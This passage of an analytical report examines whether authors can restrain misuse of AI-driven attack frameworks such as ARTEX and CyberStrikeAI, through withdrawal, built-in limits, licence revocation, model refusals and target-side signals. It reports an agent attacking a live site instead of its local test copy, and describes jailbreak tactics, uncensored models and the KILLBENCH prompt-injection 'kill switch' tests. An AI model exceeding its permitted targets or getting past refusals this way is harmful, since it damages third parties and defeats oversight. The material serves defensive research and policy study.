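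The developer Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July 2026 under the AGPL, an open-source licence. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), the project collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars within ten weeks. Attackers were using it by August, but the first public reports of this came in early October. On 8 October, 74 days after the release, Autumn-27 denied any connection to the attacks, said ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing, and announced that the project would become closed source and receive no more updates.

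The public page disappeared at about the same time. GitHub shows the same "not found" message for deleted and private projects, so outsiders can't tell whether the author erased the code or kept it. The removal didn't affect existing copies, because GitHub leaves forks in place when the owner of a public project deletes it or makes it private, and copies on people's own computers never depended on the page. An author can't disable those copies unless the code has something like a revocable licence key built in. The author also can't cancel the AGPL's permission to copy and change the code for people who follow its terms.

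Other people also continued developing ARTEX. One fork's developers describe it as a continuously maintained open-source version of the original. ReversingLabs, a software security company, examined 184 compiled copies and sorted them into 11 families built on the same core. Some had new names, and others were disguised with innocuous page titles. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on 13 November, also reports archived copies and a paid edition. On 5 December, almost two months after the withdrawal, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) still identified ARTEX in recent attacks.

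At least one of the copies contained a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. Somebody had uploaded this ready-to-run package of ARTEX to a public software registry. YAC News reports that users downloaded it about 9,000 times and that 62 internet-facing installations were running it in early November. Nobody has publicly reported an attack through the backdoor, but a penetration tester who installed this version could have exposed a client's data to strangers. The package may be older than the withdrawal, but honest users are more likely to install something like it once the author's own version is gone.

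### Counting the copies

Nobody can count the copies of ARTEX on private computers, so researchers count its consoles, the web pages people use to operate it. Each user has to host a console, and many leave theirs visible to the internet. Every build of ARTEX, including the renamed forks, has the same favicon, the small icon a browser shows beside a page's title. Researchers can look for every address that displayed this icon in the records of a company that regularly scans the internet.

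Intezer, a security company, found 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles between 1 June and 24 November 2026, of which 7,596 first appeared after the original ARTEX page was removed, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

The total counts addresses, not people using ARTEX, so a console that moved to a new server was counted twice. The median console was reachable at one address for eight days, and only about half of the 8,427 were online in the final week. 1,458 lasted 30 days or more, but consoles that first appeared in November could not have lasted that long before the data ended. Many consoles also belonged to researchers and red teams. Security companies had good reason to install ARTEX once the attacks became news, so some of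 the growth probably came from people studying it.

Other errors make the count too low. The FBI points out that scans miss consoles behind firewalls or on private networks. The method would also miss a fork with a different icon.

In a separate count published on 5 November, Censys found 1,465 hosts, according to *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026). About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, leaving roughly 815 that looked like separate deployments. A single operator may run a whole block, so even a careful count of hosts can greatly exceed the number of operators.

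The two totals conflict less than they seem to, because Censys counted the consoles that were open in early November, while Intezer counted every address seen over almost six months, including thousands that appeared after Censys had published. Intezer's figure for its final week, about 4,200, is the fairer comparison. It is still nearly three times Censys's total, but it comes from almost three weeks later and includes any console seen during the week, however briefly.

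Censys also looked for signs of who was running the consoles. On 155 of the hosts (10.6%), it found at least one other program that it classifies as a threat. This is weak evidence of crime, because the list of threats includes Cobalt Strike, which penetration testers buy, and an asset scanner by ARTEX's author. More suspiciously, 32 hosts had publicly accessible folders of tools for different stages of an attack. Both counts are good evidence that ARTEX remained easy to obtain and that more people were running it, but they are weak evidence of how many of those people were attackers.

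### Whether the removal made ARTEX spread faster

The Hacker News writes that pulling the code was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened". The figures show that ARTEX kept spreading after the removal, but not that the removal caused the increase. Simple subtraction suggests that much of the acceleration came before the code was pulled.

If 7,596 of the 8,427 consoles appeared after the removal, the other 831 appeared before it. Fewer than 10 a week appeared in August, so nearly all of the 831 must date from September or the first week of October.

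| Period | New consoles | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| August | At most about 40 | Fewer than 10 |
| 1 September to 8 October | About 780 (estimated) | About 150 |
| 8 October to 24 November | 7,596 | About 1,100 |

Consoles were already appearing more than 15 times as fast as in August while the original page was still up. If the rate had been climbing steadily, it was probably well above 150 a week by early October. The later increase, to about 1,100 a week, was also large, but it continued a trend that began before the removal.

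Publicity is an obvious alternative explanation. CrowdStrike reported on the South Korean attacks in early October, and Microsoft described the ConnectWise compromise later that month. Anyone who read these reports learned that attackers had used a free tool to break into well-defended companies. The removal may have added to the attention, but the attacks would have been news without it.

An English translation also appeared on GitHub on the day of the removal. By 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, about ten times the original's star count. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's alert, someone forked it about every two minutes.

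Most of the growth in consoles must have come from Chinese-language builds, although these numbers make the translation look like the main cause. Among consoles with a readable title, 80% displayed Chinese and only 19% English, so even if every English console appeared after the removal, they would make up only about a fifth of the new ones. The translation's popularity may largely reflect curiosity, because a fork on GitHub takes one click, whereas running a console means setting up a server and connecting a language model.

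Tools of this kind also became more common overall. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said in November the number of AI agents accessible via the internet had almost doubled since October, The Hacker News reports. ARTEX may account for much of that rise, so the Swiss figure is not an independent check.

The removal may even have slowed ARTEX's spread. Some people who read about it in October presumably looked for the original page, found nothing and gave up. Without the removal, there might have been 1,500 new consoles a week. A fair test would compare weekly counts for ARTEX with those for similar frameworks that stayed on GitHub throughout, adjusting for how much press each received.

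### CyberStrikeAI and its closed edition

The company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI on 26 November, two months after buying the framework. It announced that it had permanently removed the platform and related projects from GitHub and other open-source communities. But the project already had more than 1,300 forks by 10 October, and The Hacker News found independent forks still online four days after the announcement.

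ThreatBook had expected this, since it warned users to be vigilant about forks and question their safety. It said it made the decision because attackers around the world were increasingly using AI penetration-testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI, to attack with a speed and scale that were unimaginable until recently. A closed edition with more advanced features has replaced the free one and is available only to verified enterprises, as part of ThreatBook's RedAgents product line.

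The company also has a commercial interest in this arrangement. A free version competes with the edition it sells, and a warning about the safety of forks makes the official product more attractive. The misuse was real, and the backdoored copy of ARTEX shows the warning is sound. Concern about misuse and the wish to sell a product would both lead to the same decision, so readers can't tell from the announcement which mattered more.

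ThreatBook switched to gated release too late to do much good. Anyone could already have downloaded the code, so a criminal can keep using a fork. A small charity that tested its own network with the free version is worse off if it doesn't qualify as a verified enterprise, because it must then choose between an ageing copy, a stranger's fork and no tool at all. Gating after open publication therefore restricts honest users more than attackers. An owner who starts with a gated edition can still open it later.

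### Why some people still distribute ARTEX

For *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were offering ARTEX for public download after its author had withdrawn it. Their central argument, as the title suggests, was that taking down one more copy would achieve nothing. The interviews also dealt with requests to take the tool down, and a companion article covering them is titled *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026).

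The argument holds up well for November 2026, when thousands of forks were in circulation and an attacker who lost access to one could find another in minutes. It was much less true on 8 October, when few people outside the Chinese-speaking security world had a version they could easily read. The first people to republish ARTEX made it widely available, and later republishers gave that availability as their reason. A prominent, translated and regularly updated copy also saves its users from searching for a working version and checking it for backdoors, so the person who maintains it helps them more than someone who keeps an untouched copy in an archive.

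ThreatBook and the redistributors both knew that the tool was widely misused and that nobody could control the existing copies. ThreatBook concluded that it should stop supplying the tool even though others would continue, which at least ended its own contribution to the framework's free development. The redistributors concluded that stopping was pointless. Their argument is stronger for hosting an unmodified copy for defenders to study than for improving the tool, because the improvements would not otherwise exist.

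Forced removal also works poorly once a project has many copies, as happened with the source code of Movix, a pirate streaming site. Van der Sar, in *Pirate Site Movix's Source Code Survives Four Rounds of GitHub Takedowns*, reports that a French rightsholder group had several copies removed, including 38 forks in one week, for which it cited a Paris court order. A fresh copy was still online afterwards and receiving updates. Each takedown removed the copies it named, but anyone with a private copy could upload it again. ARTEX has far more than 38 forks, and many of its users have a stronger reason to keep it.

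### What this means for the timing of a release

An author can stop contributing to a published framework but can't take back the copies other people already have. This makes the first public upload irreversible in practice, so an author who is unsure about publishing should resolve as much of the doubt as possible beforehand.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an author believes that a framework has an 80% chance of doing good worth 10 units and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 30. Publishing it at once has a positive expected value:

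0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

Now suppose a six-month trial with vetted testers would reveal which outcome to expect, at the cost of a fifth of the benefit. The author would publish only if the news was good, so the expected value of waiting is

0.8 × 8 = 6.4.

If withdrawal worked, and could limit the harm to 3 units, publishing at once would be better still:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4.

In this example, the author should wait only because withdrawal doesn't work, and only if the trial is informative. If the author learned nothing from it, the trial would just delay the same risky decision. Vetted testers can measure how well a framework performs and how it compares with tools that are already public, but they can't measure how many criminals will want it.

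ARTEX shows why an author can't rely on early warnings after release. Its misuse had begun by August, when Intezer's data contain at most a few dozen consoles. Withdrawing it then might have worked if nobody with a copy had republished it. But the public reports that prompted the withdrawal came in October, when there had already been about 800 consoles. Investigators need time to notice an intrusion, identify the tool and publish their findings, and people keep copying the code in the meantime.

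An author also has to consider future models, because a better model could make a framework more dangerous after people have copied it, and the author can't withdraw those copies. This matters less for a jailbreak scanner, because developers of hosted models can fix the weaknesses it exploits.

Permanence helps defenders because nobody can take a useful tool away from them. Organisations that relied on the free CyberStrikeAI can still run it, although its new owner would prefer to sell them another product. This is a good reason to publish a framework openly if it is clearly more useful to defenders than to attackers. If the balance is uncertain, the author can begin with gated release or a hosted service and open the code later, when there is better evidence about similar tools. However, small organisations go without the framework in the meantime, and waiting gains little if an equally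 capable one is already public.

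## Whether built-in limits and kill switches stop misuse

An author can't take back copies of a framework, so any protection has to be in place before the first upload and keep working in copies the author doesn't control. Built-in limits are poorly suited to this because anyone with the source code can remove them. Many would-be misusers don't know how to rewrite software, but they can download an altered fork once one person has removed the limits and published it.

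### How one altered copy changes the result

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse a framework, and 5% of them, or 50, could remove its built-in limit. If those 50 keep their altered copies to themselves, the limit stops the other 950, or 95% of the total. Now suppose one of the 50 publishes a copy and 80% of the 950 find it. The limit then stops only 190 people, or 19%. In general,

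share stopped = (1 − r) × (1 − f),

where r is the share of people who can remove the limit and f is the share of the others who find an altered copy. If no copy is circulating, f is zero.

An author might respond by making the limit harder to remove, so that only 10 of the 1,000 could do it.

| People who can remove the limit | Stopped if no altered copy circulates | Stopped if 80% of the others find one |
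|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 950 (95%) | 190 (19%) |
| 10 (1%) | 990 (99%) | 198 (19.8%) |

The harder limit helps mainly by making a public copy less likely to appear. Once a copy is circulating, the harder limit stops only eight more people than the original. If each capable person independently has a 5% chance of publishing a copy, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, with 50 capable people and about 40% with 10. Taking into account the chance that no copy appears, the original limit stops about 25% of misusers on average and the harder one about 67%.

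This advantage shrinks as more people become able to change the code, for instance with the help of a coding assistant. With 200 capable people, somebody is almost certain to publish a modified copy. A professional tester with no criminal intent might remove a confirmation prompt because it is annoying and share the result, as an open-source licence allows.

The 80% is a guess, but it is plausible for a well-known framework. People forked the English version of ARTEX thousands of times within weeks, though not to get around a limit. Some misusers will avoid a stranger's copy for fear of a backdoor, which lowers f. The example overstates the harm prevented, because it counts people as stopped even if they switch to a different framework.

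A limit can work better than this if someone keeps removing altered copies from circulation, or if the control is on a computer the misuser doesn't own. Licensed software, hosted models and defended websites are each a test of one or both conditions.

### Notices and oversight inside the tool

Users could ignore the authorised-use notice on CyberStrikeAI's front page without altering any code. The Hacker News concludes that the notice did little to stop attackers from automating intrusions with the tool. The known attacks prove that some people disregarded it, but nobody has counted the people it deterred.

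The platform also had features for human oversight and for keeping evidence of each test. A supervisor can use these to check what the agent did in a professional test, but in an intrusion the attacker is the supervisor and the evidence is on the attacker's own server. Oversight features therefore help an organisation control its own staff and agents, but they don't let the tool's author control how strangers use it.

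To fix this, ThreatBook now checks customers before giving them the program, rather than building a stronger limit into the open version. Another security company has sold a closed attack tool this way for years, but criminals have still used it extensively.

### Cobalt Strike and its pirated copies

Cobalt Strike, released in 2012, is a conventional tool that a person operates, not an AI framework, but it is the best-documented test of whether a vendor can control who uses attack software. Its main component, Beacon, runs on a compromised computer and takes instructions from a server that the tester controls. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), the tool's owner, Fortra, vets buyers and requires them to comply with usage restrictions and export controls.

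Criminals obtained the tool anyway by cracking older versions, or altering them to run without a valid licence. The source code also leaked, and Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) lists its long availability among the reasons the tool remains so common. Keeping the code closed probably reduced the number of people who could remove the licence check, but cracked copies still reached a great many people who lacked the skill to remove it themselves.

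Microsoft linked the ransomware families associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Attackers also used such copies against the government of Costa Rica and Ireland's health service. Microsoft reports that hackers used them to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years.

Fortra and Microsoft have been trying to make the cracked copies harder to use since 2023. On 31 March that year, a US federal court allowed them and Health-ISAC, a non-profit through which healthcare organisations share security information, to disrupt the servers behind the copies. They notify internet providers and national response teams, who help take the servers offline. This cuts criminals off from the computers they have infected, even if nobody knows who the criminals are.

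The case included copyright claims, which were unlikely to deter the criminals but gave the owners legal grounds to ask a court to act against the servers. The author of an open-source framework has no similar claim against someone who forks it and follows the licence.

Fortra's partners did not expect their legal action to end the misuse. Pallardy reports in *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals* that Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, thought the disruption would strain the criminals' resources but not halt their operations. Microsoft expected the criminals to try again and described the action as "not one and done".

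Police later joined in. In 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency led an operation against 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86%) were offline. Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* gives the results of the whole campaign up to about March 2025:

- The number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years.
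- The partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains.
- The average time between detecting a copy and taking it down was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

### Whether the takedowns reduced misuse

Fortra has an interest in showing that it controls its product, so outside counts are a useful check. They support the claim of a large fall, though perhaps a later and less steady one. Spamhaus tracks the servers that criminals use to control infected computers. In the second half of 2025, several months after Fortra announced the 80% fall, Spamhaus found 3,451 of these servers running Cobalt Strike, more than for any other program on its list. In the first half of 2026 the number dropped 68% to 1,110, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026).

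Over the same period, the number of servers running Sliver, an open-source tool with a similar purpose, rose by 58%, from 1,904 to 3,008. Spamhaus leaves open whether the fall in Cobalt Strike servers came from disruption, a change of tools or both. Cobalt Strike lost 2,341 servers and Sliver gained 1,104, so moves to Sliver would explain less than half of the fall even if every additional Sliver server had replaced a Cobalt Strike one.

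The 68% may also be too high. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a sharp, brief rise in Cobalt Strike servers on one organisation's newly acquired networks in December 2025. If Spamhaus counted those servers, its starting figure was unusually large. Recorded Future found a much smaller change a year earlier. Cobalt Strike's share of the control servers it linked to offensive tools fell from about two-thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025, partly because the company had begun tracking more tools. Recorded Future also notes that most of these tools have both legitimate and malicious users, so its figures include legitimate use as well as crime.

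Enforcement has probably made pirated copies scarcer. In the invented example, if only 40% of the others could find an altered copy, the limit would stop 57% of misusers instead of 19%. But Fortra needed a court order, an international police operation and years of takedown notices to achieve this, and a university group or volunteer maintainer could not sustain that effort. Sliver's growth also suggests that some attackers responded by moving to a tool they can copy legally.

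### What revoking every licence key can and cannot do

Fortra has also used its closest equivalent to a kill switch. *Cobalt Strike licenses revoked by Fortra after security incident* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company took the Cobalt Strike download server offline on 30 November 2026 after detecting what it called "an AI-driven cybersecurity event". A week later, Fortra announced that it had revoked all current licence keys. *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident* (Martin, 2026) notes that the company has not disclosed how the attackers got in, whether they obtained any licensing material, or why it revoked every key. Fortra has not explained the role of AI either.

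Harrison (2026), in *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance*, explains that Fortra is revoking old licences by releasing version 4.13.1, which does the same things as version 4.13 but rejects its licences, and sending every customer a new key. A stolen old key therefore cannot be used to run the new version, but existing installations of 4.13 keep working until their licences expire. Cimpanu (2026), in *Cobalt Strike revokes all licenses after hack*, adds that the revocation affects only the installation process.

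| Copy of Cobalt Strike | Effect of the revocation |
|---|---|
| New installation of version 4.13.1 | Needs a new key |
| Version 4.13, already installed with a valid licence | Works until the licence expires |
| Older cracked copy | None, because it runs without a valid key |
| Copy that somebody builds from the leaked source code | None, if the builder leaves out the licence check |

Revoking the keys was a sensible precaution if Fortra feared that somebody had stolen them, but it didn't stop people from using copies that were already cracked. Most of the inconvenience fell on legitimate customers, who went more than a week without downloads and have to install a new version.

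Fortra could have built a stronger switch that also disabled running copies. That would have interrupted customers in the middle of authorised tests, and pirates would have removed the switch along with the licence check. An intruder who gained control of the switch could also have disabled every honest customer's copy at once. Intrusion was a relevant risk because Fortra revoked the keys in response to a security incident on its own systems.

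### Refusals and closed accounts at the model

An agentic offensive framework can do little without a language model. Even a fork of ARTEX with every internal limit deleted has to send its requests to one. When the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse requests and close accounts, and nobody can remove those controls by altering the framework.

Scale AI, which tests models for their developers, measured how often these refusals fail. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers and recorded a violation if an answer was oriented toward attack and specific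 enough to act on.

The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts, or roughly 810. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts. Refusal can therefore work well on hosted models, although some developers are much better at it than others.

The figures probably understate what a persistent attacker could get, because each prompt was a single message. Oathout and colleagues point out that attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless, so they recommend scoring a conversation as a whole. Attackers can also repeat a request, so a violation rate under 1% per prompt does not mean that under 1% of attackers succeed.

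Models can also behave differently as agents. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) gave models harmful tasks to carry out on practice websites, using known jailbreak patterns to disguise the requests. GPT-5.2 completed 37.8% of the tasks and Grok-4.3 completed 92.7%, although both are closed models. These rates are not directly comparable with Scale AI's because the tasks, disguises and models were different. They suggest, however, that developers should test refusals with the model acting as an agent, as Oathout and colleagues also advise.

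A model's refusals, even if perfect, would affect only the people who use that model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and once one person removes its refusals, others can use the uncensored version, just as they can use an altered fork of an attack framework. The Apereo attacker probably used a customised open-weight model, so a hosted provider would have had no request to refuse. Refusals therefore disadvantage a skilled attacker mainly by the difference in ability between the best hosted model and the best open one.

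Closing accounts has a different weakness because the developer must first notice the misuse. Oathout and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic discovered the attacks only after they had begun. It could investigate because the requests went through its servers, whereas whoever published a downloadable framework would have seen nothing. Some attackers also run models with stolen access keys, as Amazon found in the ARTEX campaigns, and closing those accounts also cuts off their owners.

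Stricter refusals also hurt defenders. Oathout and colleagues state that most people who ask models for security help are developers, students and defenders. If a model won't explain a port scanner (a program that finds open connections on a network), a defender loses help, while an attacker turns to a more permissive model. They therefore count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. When assessing a model, they would rate the same working scanner as a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but critical if the user named a target. This distinction is sensible, but the model has to rely on the user's claim about whose code it is.

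### KILLBENCH and signals at the target

The owner of a website under attack controls what the attacking agent reads there, but not the framework or the model. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to test whether this is enough to stop the agent. They use prompt injection against the attacker by putting text on a web page that is intended to make an agent abandon a harmful task. They call this an external kill switch because it requires no access to the agent's software.

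KILLBENCH has 800 tasks. In 550 of them the agent receives a disguised harmful request, such as one to collect personal data or to scan a site for vulnerabilities. The other 250 are harmless and show whether the signal also stops honest agents. Lee and colleagues tested four kinds of agent:

- an ordinary agent that reads text
- an agent that also interprets images
- an agent with instructions to ignore any signal to stop
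- an agent running on an uncensored open-weight model

The signal always appeared on the second page the agent visited. Agents sometimes refused the task before getting that far, so the main measure leaves those runs out:

halt rate = runs that stopped as soon as the agent read the signal ÷ runs that reached the signal.

An agent that carried out part of the harmful task and then stopped did not count as halted.

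The researchers compared four signals: a handwritten order to stop; a legal notice citing American, British and European laws; a string of characters they had optimised against a different model; and AutoGuard, which came from an automated search. In that search, a language model proposed texts, and the researchers tried them on a panel of models to select the one that worked most widely. The panel did not include any of the models in the final test. AutoGuard's text leads the agent to conclude that its task is illegitimate instead of ordering it to stop.

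| Signal | Halt rate, average of all tests | Halt rate, uncensored agent | Harmless tasks completed by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten order | 46.3% | 36.4% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 0% | 48.4% |

Halt rates varied widely around the averages. AutoGuard halted 98.1% of runs by the image-reading agent on Grok-4.3. Across all four signals, the average halt rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4, an open-weight model.

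The most encouraging result is for the uncensored agent. Removing the model's refusals made it ignore the legal notice almost completely, but AutoGuard and the handwritten order still halted it more than a third of the time. Lee and colleagues explain that uncensoring changes how a model responds to its user but leaves its tendency to follow instructions in web pages largely intact. A targeted website might therefore stop some attacks that model developers can't prevent by training models to refuse.

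Attackers can remove much of this benefit by preparing the agent in advance. When the agent's instructions told it to ignore signals to stop, AutoGuard's average halt rate was 16.4% and the handwritten order's was 7.7%. One person can also add such instructions to an altered fork of a published framework, and everyone who later uses that fork will have them.

An attacker can also start again after a halt. If a signal stops 47% of runs and each run is independent, the chance that at least one of five runs gets past it is 1 − 0.47^5, or about 98%. Real runs may not be independent, since a given agent might stop at a given page every time. Even so, an owner would need to treat the first halt as a warning and block the attacker before the next attempt.

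The signals also disrupted harmless tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of these tasks without a signal, but only 22.0% with AutoGuard and hardly any with the handwritten order. The optimised string was less disruptive, mainly because agents tended to ignore it. Lee and colleagues suggest putting signals only where misuse would do most harm, such as on account settings, payment pages and bulk downloads. A company's internal servers might also be suitable, because an outside agent has no legitimate reason to be there unless the company has hired a tester.

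KILLBENCH measures whether an agent obeys a signal it has read, so its results are upper limits on what a real signal would achieve. A real agent might never visit the page, or its software might remove the signal before the model sees it. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once and tested harmless tasks on only one model. They also recorded whether agents stopped, not whether the harmful tasks would have succeeded. All the tests used websites, whereas a framework such as ARTEX runs scanners and other security tools across whole networks. It is still unclear whether a signal could halt that kind of intrusion.

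### Accidental, casual and determined users

How well a built-in limit prevents misuse depends on who is using the framework. Casual misusers fall between accidental users and determined misusers. They know they lack permission and will attack if it is easy, but they won't alter the code.

| Where the control is | Accidental user | Casual misuser | Determined misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an open-source tool | Effective if the tool checks every action | Effective until someone publishes an altered copy | Ineffective |
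| With the vendor of a closed tool | Little help, because an approved customer can still make a mistake | Effective while cracked copies are hard to find | Adds cost and delay |
| At a hosted model | Some help, if the model recognises that it has the wrong target | Blocks many requests, but not on open-weight models | Adds delay until the user changes models |
| At the target | May halt a stray agent | May halt an agent without special instructions | Weak once the agent has instructions to ignore it |

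A simple limit could have prevented an accident in late November 2026. A security researcher wanted an AI agent to attack a local copy of Hex.pm, which distributes software packages for the programming languages Elixir and Erlang, but the agent attacked the real site. Cimpanu reports that the researcher told the site's staff within an hour of the first exploit. A list of permitted targets containing only the local copy, enforced by software outside the model, should have blocked the attack. The researcher would have had no reason to remove the list or look for a fork without it, so the argument that users can bypass limits with an altered fork does not apply to accidents.

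Casual misusers can use whatever more capable people publish, so a limit that only experts can remove may seem strong on the day of release but be ineffective against casual misusers a month later, once someone shares a cracked copy. Controls that someone actively maintains, such as takedowns of cracked copies and refusals by hosted models, continue to affect these users. Both need an organisation with money and staff, which most people who release free frameworks don't have.

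Determined misusers can get around every control in the table. A state-backed group can crack a licensed tool or build its own, and the Apereo attacker apparently needed neither a hosted model nor any framework that investigators could name. A limit may still slow such people down or force them to use a weaker model, but developers who publish a dangerous framework can't rely on the limit to prevent an attack.

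## Whether conferences, code hosts and the law restrain release

If authors can't recall their code and people who misuse it can remove its limits, any further restraint has to come from others. Conferences can reject a paper, code hosts such as GitHub can take down a project, and courts can punish an author. But none of these exists mainly to keep attack tools out of circulation, and conferences and code hosts often encourage researchers to share more code.

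### What researchers report about misuse

Happe and Cito audited 54 papers to find out whether researchers who build autonomous attack agents report any steps to prevent misuse. They looked for papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, programs that only generate exploits, and industry threat reports.

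Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, on 8 June 2026 and found 215 candidate papers, of which 35 qualified. Because Scopus covers preprints (papers posted online before peer review) poorly, they also screened 186 papers that cite two early works in the field, which added 19 more. They had co-written five of the 54 papers.

Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven dimensions. Most came from the 2026 rules of six security conferences and the Menlo Report, a 2012 US government document on the ethics of computing research. They added their own dimension on future models.

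| Dimension | Result for the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Ethics section | 20 had a titled section; 17 discussed ethics elsewhere |
| Stakeholders and benefits | 30 named two or more affected groups; 24 named one |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | 4 weighed them and explained the decision to go ahead; 20 only mentioned both |
| Dual use | 19 gave a concrete example or effect; 12 mentioned it in general terms |
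| Future models | 2 warned that better models could increase harm; 7 mentioned only improvements |
| Protection of the experiment | 18 described at least two safeguards; 31 described one |
| Ethics review | 1 mentioned a review; 9 others may have needed one |
| Disclosure of new vulnerabilities | The only paper that found any reported them to the vendors |
| Disclosure of bypassed safeguards | 9 bypassed a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling its developer; 3 chose a model with weaker safeguards |
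| Release of the code | 21 published it; 6 printed attack prompts without the full code; 4 withheld or gated it for security reasons; 23 did not say |
| Advice for defenders | 4 gave advice specific to language models; 13 gave general advice |

Happe coded all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. As a check, they had two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, code the papers using the same written definitions, and both researchers reviewed every conflict. This should have caught many mistakes. But the two researchers had also designed the coding scheme, so an independent team might code some papers differently.

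The main finding is that 31 papers (57%) mentioned dual use, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete measure against misuse. The measures that counted were disclosing a vulnerability or bypass, restricting access to the code for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to language models. Many more papers, 49 (91%), described how the researchers protected the experiment, for example by running the agent on an isolated machine, but these protections do not prevent later misuse.

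The size of the gap depends on how generously one counts. If general security advice counts as a measure, the 15% rises to 33%. In the most charitable reading they could think of, Happe and Cito assumed that researchers who didn't mention releasing their code had withheld it to prevent abuse, and that those who protected their laboratory were also thinking of misuse. On that reading, 52 papers recognised the risk and 38 reported some response.

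Of the audited papers, 39% published their code, 7% withheld it or restricted access to it for security reasons, and 43% gave no information about its release. The remaining 11% printed attack prompts. Papers that released code or prompts mentioned dual use more often than those that released neither (19 of 27 versus 12 of 27), but only four papers in each group included concrete measures. The audit therefore gives no evidence that researchers who publish their code are less aware of misuse.

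There is also little sign that peer review restrained release before the 2026 rules. All four papers that restricted their code for security reasons were preprints. Preprints also discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as peer-reviewed papers, but they also released code or prompts more often (68% against 40%). With so few papers, any of these differences could be due to chance.

The audit measures only what researchers reported. A team may have warned a model's developer privately or put its code online after the paper appeared, so Happe and Cito treat a missing statement as a gap in reporting, not as evidence of misconduct. Their results also apply only to research on agents that attack computers and networks, not to jailbreak research.

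### Release statements in jailbreak research

In the release statements of three papers on model-testing frameworks, the researchers all recognise that better attack tools could do harm, but they differ considerably in what they propose to do about it.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that reads new research and adds attacks from it to its collection. The paper's impact statement warns that increasingly advanced frameworks could make attacks more harmful and outpace defences. It calls for more research on defence but sets no conditions for releasing the framework and proposes no limits on its use. In the audit's terms, the paper recognises the risk but does not mitigate it.

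In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make a reference version of their code public but promise not to release full transcripts that contain complete harmful answers, or the individual attack techniques separated from the program that coordinates them. Withholding the transcripts keeps those answers out of circulation, but it does less to stop someone from obtaining similar ones, because a user can run the public code against a model and produce new transcripts.

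Shen and colleagues also explain why they did not formally notify the developers of the models they tested. Their framework combines published techniques, so they regard their results as a measurement of a known weakness, not as a new vulnerability. They offer to share details with affected developers on request. When earlier work uncovered specific faults in live services, they reported the faults to the providers and confirmed the fixes before publication.

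This distinction is reasonable, since nobody can patch a general susceptibility to persuasion the way they would patch a faulty login page. But developers might learn from seeing which combinations worked on their models, and an offer to share details on request reaches only those who read the paper and ask.

*Paper2Skill* recommends the most demanding policy of the three, with a risk review before release and matching access conditions. The researchers' declaration does not include the conclusions of any such review of their own materials, and the paper's appendices include the instructions their system gives to language models. The recommendation is therefore more useful as a standard for others than as a description of what this team did.

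Under Happe and Cito's scheme, AMT-X would count simply as an open release because its code is public. A future audit of jailbreak research would need finer categories, because researchers can publish a program while withholding its outputs, and these choices affect misuse differently.

### What the main security conferences require

USENIX Security is a leading academic conference on computer security, and its 2026 rules were the most detailed of the six that Happe and Cito compared. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) required every paper to include an appendix of up to one page titled "Ethical Considerations". Authors had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, and list the harms they had reduced and those they had not. They also had to explain separately why they went ahead with the research and why they decided to publish it.

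The conference's chairs could reject a paper without review if this appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly titled. USENIX also told authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. It did not let a university ethics board's approval replace the authors' own analysis, because such boards may know little about computer security. ACM CCS, another leading conference, follows the same guidelines and warns that a board's approval is not always sufficient.

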